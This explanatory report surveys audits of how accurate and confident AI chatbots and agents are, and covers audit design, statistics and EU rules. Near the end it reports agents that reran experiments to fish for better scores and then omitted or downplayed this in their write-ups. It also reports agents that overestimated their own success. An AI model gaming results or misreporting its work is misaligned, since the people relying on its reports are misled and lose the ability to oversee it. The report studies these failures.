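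In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put a core set of 30 ordinary news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Problems with sources were the most common, at 31%, and 20% of answers had significant inaccuracies. In the BBC's portion of the data, 37% of answers had a significant issue, down from 51% in a test six months earlier.

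The conditions differed slightly from normal use. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies' crawlers lifted those blocks for the test.

The EBU's evidence of overconfidence comes from the journalists' comments and from how rarely the assistants refused to answer, because the journalists did not rate how confident the answers sounded. The assistants declined only 17 of 3,113 questions. In one answer, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death. When asked in Finnish why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied this had happened and suggested that the user was thinking of a science fiction film. A companion toolkit from the EBU lists "over-confident tone" among the errors assistants make, so a future round could rate it directly.

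A later news audit, Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, found at least one factual error in about 30% of answers, ranging from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok. These results aren't directly comparable with the EBU's, because Forum AI used AI judges calibrated against experts and counted any verifiable error, not just significant ones.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asks chatbots about false claims that are already spreading. NewsGuard (2025) compared its audits from August 2024 and August 2025:

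| Audit | Debunked the claim | Repeated the claim | Declined | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 51% | 18% | 31% | 33 | −3 |
| August 2025 | 65% | 35% | 0% | 30 | −40 |

The last two columns apply the scoring rule from the previous section, with 1 point for a right answer and a deduction for a wrong one. The chatbots debunked more claims in 2025, but they also repeated almost twice as many as before. If a false answer does about as much harm as a right one does good, the two years score nearly the same. If it does three times as much harm, the chatbots became much worse when they stopped declining to answer.

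NewsGuard asks chatbots only about known falsehoods on controversial topics, so its rate doesn't apply to everyday questions. News coverage can overgeneralize such figures, as when *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* (Desmarais, 2025) reported that chatbots give false information in one in three answers. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28% for January 2026, across 11 chatbots and ten false claims. With so few claims in a round, some of the drop from 35% may be because this round's claims were easier to debunk.

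The Open Data Institute, a UK non-profit, generated more than 22,000 questions about public services and compared AI models' answers with information on the government website gov.uk. The models were generally accurate, but some of their errors were serious. One told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available. The same model gave a small charity a tax deadline without asking about its legal form, which determines the deadline. Another model said that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate required a court order.

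Some models buried accurate information in very long answers, but they became less accurate when the researchers made them more concise. Steyvers and colleagues found that long explanations also make people more confident without helping them spot errors. The institute tested models, including small open ones, rather than the apps people use.

| Audit | Questions | What it recorded about confidence |
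|---|---|---|
| Full Fact, 2026 | 22, repeated daily for ten weeks | Communicating uncertainty is one part of "transparency" |
| Tow Center, in CJR, 2025 | 200 excerpts, each put once to eight tools | Hedging phrases and refusals |
| BBC and EBU, 2025 | 30 core questions in 14 languages | Refusals and journalists' comments, but no rating |
| NewsGuard, 2025 | Known false claims | Refusals |
| Open Data Institute | More than 22,000 generated questions | No rating; it compared facts with gov.uk |

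Full Fact comes closest to grading expressed confidence, but its transparency criterion also covers sources, limitations and opinion. A chatbot with excellent links and no hedges could therefore get the same mark as one with poor links and well-placed hedges. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact promises to publish the results in full, so other researchers could rate the confidence expressed in the saved answers.

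### A procedure for auditing confidence

The best features of these audits can be combined into one procedure.

1. **Choose questions that people really ask.** The BBC and EBU drew theirs from audience searches. An auditor should fix the list before seeing any answers and include some questions that nobody can answer yet, as well as some with a mistake in them. Which? asked how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance", although the yearly limit for these tax-free accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error.
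2. **Write dated reference answers.** Each one needs a source and a list of what a complete answer must include, such as the rule in each UK nation. If the facts change during the audit, the reference answer must change on the same day. The EBU's journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.
3. **Save the whole screen.** Warnings, source icons and layout can all affect perceived confidence, so the text alone is not enough. Which? used a clean browser for each question and filmed the searches. The auditor should also record the date, location, subscription and any model name on display.
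4. **Grade correctness and confidence separately.** One group of people marks the facts against the reference answer. Another group, without that answer, estimates how likely to be correct the product makes its reply seem, much as raters did for single hedges. Refusals get their own category.
5. **Repeat the questions on a schedule.** A log of product updates and changes in the facts helps explain why an answer changed.
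6. **Report by topic and kind of uncertainty.** An average hides large differences. Leaving sources aside, the EBU found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of those about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar.

Graders should not know which product they are judging, but a full screenshot reveals it. Fact-checkers can work from the plain text alone, with the product's name removed. The people who rate expressed confidence need to see the screen, so they will often recognise the product, but they can still work without knowing whether the answer is right.

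Auditors also have to decide beforehand how to mark partly correct answers. In the 2024 election test, ChatGPT named three party leaders correctly and one who had already resigned. The Reuters Institute's researchers counted the answer as wrong but acknowledged that a more lenient marker could have called it partly correct. Having two people mark the same sample of answers would show how much the results depend on such judgements.

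Audits should also break results down by language. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* found that chatbots relied heavily on English-language sources even for questions about news in other languages, so an audit in English may make a chatbot look better than it is for people who use it in Hindi.

Suppose an audit of 100 questions gives these results:

| How the answer sounded | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
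|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 70 | 15 | 82% |
| Unsure | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| All | 80 | 20 | 80% |

An audit that measured only accuracy would report 80%. The fuller table also shows that the product sounded sure in 15 of its 20 wrong answers, so a user who double-checked only the hedged replies would miss those 15 errors.

### How many questions an audit needs

A result from 100 questions is only a rough estimate. If the questions are independent of one another, the 95% interval around an accuracy of p is approximately

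p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 100, the interval is about 8 percentage points either way, or 72% to 88%. Halving the interval takes four times as many questions. In the example above, the interval for the accuracy of the 15 unsure answers is about 24 points either way, so the audit can't show that hedged answers are less reliable than the others.

Small differences between products need the same caution. In the Reuters Institute's test, Perplexity was right 83% of the time and ChatGPT 78%. Because both answered the same questions, the comparison depends on the questions that only one of them got right. If Perplexity alone was right on ten questions and ChatGPT alone on five, a split at least that uneven would occur about 30% of the time even if the two were equally accurate.

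Asking 22 questions every day for 70 days produces 1,540 answers per chatbot, which looks like a far larger sample. But today's answer to a question is a good guide to tomorrow's, so each repeat adds little information about how the chatbot would do on other questions. Let ρ be the correlation between two answers to the same question in whether they are correct. With m repeats of each question, n answers are worth about

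n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 22 questions, 70 repeats and 80% accuracy, the result depends heavily on ρ:

| Correlation between repeats (ρ) | Equivalent independent questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,540 | ±2 points |
| 0.1 | 195 | ±6 points |
| 0.5 | 43 | ±12 points |
| 0.9 | 24 | ±16 points |
| 1 | 22 | ±17 points |

Asking five chatbots the same 22 questions helps compare them, but the sample still has only 22 questions, and an unusually hard topic affects all five chatbots.

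A reliability diagram makes the shortage worse because it divides the answers into groups. With ten levels of confidence, each point would be based on about two questions. If the chatbot got one right every day and the other wrong every day, the point would be at 50%. It would appear to be based on 140 answers, yet replacing one question could move it to 0% or 100%. If accuracy were 80% at every level, a margin of error of 8 percentage points at each level would require about 1,000 independent questions, spread evenly across the ten levels. An audit of a few hundred questions should use only two or three levels, such as "sure", "unsure" and "declined".

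Daily repeats are also useful for measuring how stable each answer is. Imagine a chatbot that answers one question correctly on 42 of 70 days and sounds certain every time. It is right on only 60% of days, so its tone is overconfident for that question. If the 28 wrong days all come first, a product update or a new web page probably fixed the error. If right and wrong days alternate, the product is unreliable on that question, and a hedge would be appropriate every day. Full Fact's design is well suited to finding such cases, while a broad set of questions asked once, like the Tow Center's, is better for estimating an overall error rate. An auditor with a limited budget could ask several hundred questions once and repeat a small random subset every day.

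### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to disclose accuracy figures themselves. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate, and providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must state the accuracy users can expect and any known circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for specific groups of people and explain how to interpret the output.

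These duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote face recognition, recruitment and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. They also include AI in certain regulated products, including many medical devices. A system that decides whether someone gets a benefit would normally count as high-risk, but a general chatbot that explains the rules normally would not.

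The duties for Annex III uses were due to start in August 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and postponed the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or a police force, not necessarily to the patient or suspect whom its output affects. Neither article mentions calibration, so a provider could declare 95% accuracy without disclosing how often the system is right when it shows 95% confidence. Article 50 requires providers of ordinary chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious, but it does not require them to disclose how often the chatbot's answers are correct.

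## Agents' estimates of their own success

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a long task, for example by searching the web, editing files or running code. It may work for hours and then report "done". If a user asks an agent for a table of the years in which 20 bridges opened, the user needs to know how likely the whole table is to be right, which entries are in doubt and what the agent assumed, for example that a bridge "opened" on its first day of traffic rather than at the official ceremony a month later.

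### How errors add up

If the agent has a 99% chance of getting each year right, and its errors are independent of one another, the chance that all 20 are right is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each bridge right and its errors are independent, it has an 82% chance of producing a perfect table of 20 bridges and a 37% chance of producing a perfect table of 100. Slight overconfidence about each step can therefore make an agent very overconfident about the whole task. If the true rate per bridge is 97% instead of 99%, the chance of a perfect table of 20 falls from 82% to 54%.

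An agent's steps are rarely independent. The agent might take every year from one website that lists when construction began, which would make most of the table wrong at once. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed can range from 80%, if no two steps ever fail together, to 99%, if all the steps always fail together. Failure is less likely in the second case, but it makes every entry wrong.

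The steps of many tasks also run in sequence, so an early mistake, such as picking the wrong town, makes later steps more likely to fail. But agents can catch some of their own errors. If comparing each year with a second source corrected half of the mistakes, the 82% would rise to 90%. Multiplying the confidence of each step therefore gives a poor estimate for the whole task, so developers have to measure success on whole tasks.

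### Predictions before, during and after a task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates on 100 programming tasks. Each task required changes to an existing software project, on average 107 lines across four files, and took an agent up to about 15 minutes. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the first agent's chance of success. Beforehand it saw only the task and the existing code, partway through it saw the work so far, and afterwards it saw the finished change.

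| When the agent made its estimate | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, with a prompt to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

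(The "before" and "find bugs" rows add the published overconfidence to the actual success rate.)

Estimates made after the work were 34 to 55 percentage points too high and barely separated successes from failures, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58. Estimates made beforehand did slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64, although the agent had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a reviewing agent is reassured by seeing plausible-looking code, whereas an agent with no code to look at has to think about how hard the task is. With only 100 tasks, the difference could be due to chance.

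The estimates made during the work look better calibrated for GPT and Claude, but they were not much more useful. Confidence fell in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, and it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Claude's average drop was larger in successful runs, at 46 points compared with 38. A user who cancelled runs when confidence fell would have lost successful runs as well as failed ones. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point.

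For all three models, always forecasting the model's overall success rate would have scored better than the model's own estimates made before or after the work. GPT succeeded on 35% of tasks, and always stating 35% gives a Brier score of 0.23, while its own estimates scored between 0.31 and 0.40. A user can only make this forecast if someone has recorded how similar tasks turned out.

These models are no longer the newest, and the reviewing agents could read the code but not run it. An agent that can run tests has better evidence and might judge its work more accurately.

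### Does it help to look for faults?

An ordinary reviewing prompt tells the agent to check whether the code is correct. Kaddour and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the agent to find problems first and then estimate the chance of success. In one task, the agent had added a single line so that a library website would show an extra book identifier, but the change failed. With the ordinary prompt, the reviewer judged the line sensible and estimated an 85% chance of success. With the bug-finding prompt, the reviewer estimated 25% after tracing the code and finding that a later function would drop the identifier.

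Across all 100 tasks, the bug-finding prompt cut expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini, and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The average estimate was still 20 to 40 points too high. For GPT, each review also cost more than twice as much.

Lower estimates do not necessarily separate successes from failures any better. GPT's fell by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failed ones, so the prompt lowered its estimates without helping it tell the two apart. Correcting GPT's ordinary estimates with a fitted curve reduced their calibration error to 0.01, far below the error with the prompt. But the ordinary estimates discriminated so poorly that the corrected ones were probably all close to 35%, which makes them about as informative as those of the chatbot in the first section that always says 72%. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on failed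 tasks than on successful ones, as they should after a useful review, but neither difference was statistically significant.

### Models as judges of their own work

Even the newest models produce work that needs checking. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six of them tasks its staff do, and that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. An agent may judge such work poorly if it favours its own output.

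Kaddour and colleagues tested whether models favour their own code on 25 programming tasks, with mixed results. GPT gave its own code an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's code 51%, but Gemini gave GPT's code 91% and its own 72%. GPT's code did succeed more often in the main study, so both gaps may partly reflect a real difference between the two models' code. All four averages were too high, so favouring their own work can't fully explain the models' overconfidence.

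Asking a different model for a second opinion doesn't solve the problem either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

### Holding doubtful actions for a person

Some actions, such as sending an email or making a trade, are hard to undo. A product can let an agent take such an action alone only when a confidence score is above a threshold, and otherwise hold the action for a person to review. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) presents a score for this purpose that doesn't depend on the agent's self-assessment.

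Their calibrator is a separate, fairly small language model trained on 32,419 answers from seven models, with each answer marked right or wrong. The calibrator reads the question, the answer and, if known, the name of the model that wrote it. Its score is the probability it gives to "correct" rather than "incorrect". It needs only text, so it works with products that don't expose the internal confidence measures described earlier.

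On new questions the calibrator reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.61 for the percentages the models stated themselves. Removing words such as "maybe" from the answers hardly changed the results, so the calibrator wasn't relying only on such words. Hayes and colleagues also calculated what share of answers could pass automatically if 90% or 95% of those that passed had to be correct.

| Model that wrote the answers | Passed at 90% accuracy | Passed at 95% accuracy |
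|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 29% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5 | 27% | 21% |

People would have to review the other 65% to 73% of answers at the lower standard and about 80% to 85% at the higher one. The questions were hard, and the models got only about half of them right, so a smaller share of answers should need review on easier work.

Even so, 90% is a low standard for actions that can't be reversed. Out of 1,000 proposed payments, the gate would approve between 270 and 350, and 27 to 35 of those would be wrong. If a task needs five approved actions in a row, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, all five would be right only 59% of the time.

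The test used answers to benchmark questions rather than the actions of working agents, so it is limited evidence about agents. The calibrator cuts each answer to 800 characters, a tiny part of the record an agent produces in several hours. When Hayes and colleagues applied it to single steps of a model's reasoning, its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than guessing, so users can't rely on it to choose which step to check. It also needs refitting for each new model. On four models left out of its training, calibration error averaged 0.26, and fell to 0.06 after the researchers refitted the scores with 100 marked answers. If a company replaced the model behind its agent without refitting, the answers that passed its 90% gate might no longer be correct 90% of the time.

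### Misjudging and misreporting

An agent that wrongly reports a task as done has either misjudged its work or misreported it. If it misjudged the work, it missed the problem, so its working notes and its report contain the same error. If it misreported the work, its report omits a problem recorded in its notes.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, Epoch, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models. Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities instead of a fault in its own set-up. This looks like an honest mistake, and a reader of Astra's report who knew the limit could have spotted it.

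In the other, more worrying case, Owen and Bye (2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a better way of training language models. When the agents made little progress, both repeated almost identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so keeping only the best score makes a useless method look good. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level.

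Both agents' transcripts show they recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them in its write-up only in passing and only for some measures. Sol left them out of its write-up. Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion, but in either case someone who read only the write-ups would have been misled.

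Misjudgement and misreporting need different remedies. A user can adjust for a consistent misjudgement. If an agent has succeeded 35% of the time when it estimated 73%, its success rate is probably similar when it gives that estimate today. Misreporting is harder to adjust for, because the report omits facts the user needs. To catch it, someone has to compare the report with the agent's logs, which takes much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

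### Signals that users can check

Current agents mostly signal doubt through their actions rather than through percentages. According to OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, the model fills in routine gaps itself and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it can ask while continuing with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If the user doesn't respond, it proceeds on assumptions where that seems sensible but waits before consequential decisions. Separate safety checks can also pause a task and ask the user to review an action that may be risky or unauthorised. Such a pause doesn't mean that the action is likely to fail.

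People may treat an assistant's clarifying question as evidence that the rest of its work is sound, when it shows only that the request was missing something. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation. Everyone saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement that the participant had been given, such as having the lock installed within a week.

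People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including the wrong ones. They were more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install a lock personally or hire someone, then make a recommendation that followed that preference but missed the deadline. The researchers planted the errors, so the questions could not prevent any, though in a real product they sometimes would.

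The signals differ in how far a user can verify them without relying on the agent:

| Signal | What it tells the user | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | The request lacks a detail | The user can judge whether the detail matters, but not what the agent failed to ask |
| Request for approval | The next action may have serious effects | Inspect the action itself, not only the agent's description |
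| Test results | The work passed certain checks | Rerun the tests, preferably ones the agent neither wrote nor changed |
| List of assumptions | The agent made these choices for the user | Compare each with what the user wanted; the list may be incomplete |
| Chance of success | The agent's own estimate | Compare many past estimates with the results |

Test results are the strongest of these kinds of evidence when someone else wrote the tests. If the agent wrote them, the tests may contain the same misunderstanding as the work. For example, an agent that thinks "opened" means the official ceremony will test its table for ceremony dates, and the table will pass.

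A more useful completion report for the bridges might read: "Eighteen years match two separate sources. The other two each come from one newspaper article. I used the first day of traffic as the opening date." The user can check the two doubtful years first and correct the assumption about opening dates if it is wrong. The company could add how many similar tasks passed an independent check, such as 35 out of 100. In the programming study, that figure would have been a better guide than the agent's own estimate, whether made before or after the work.
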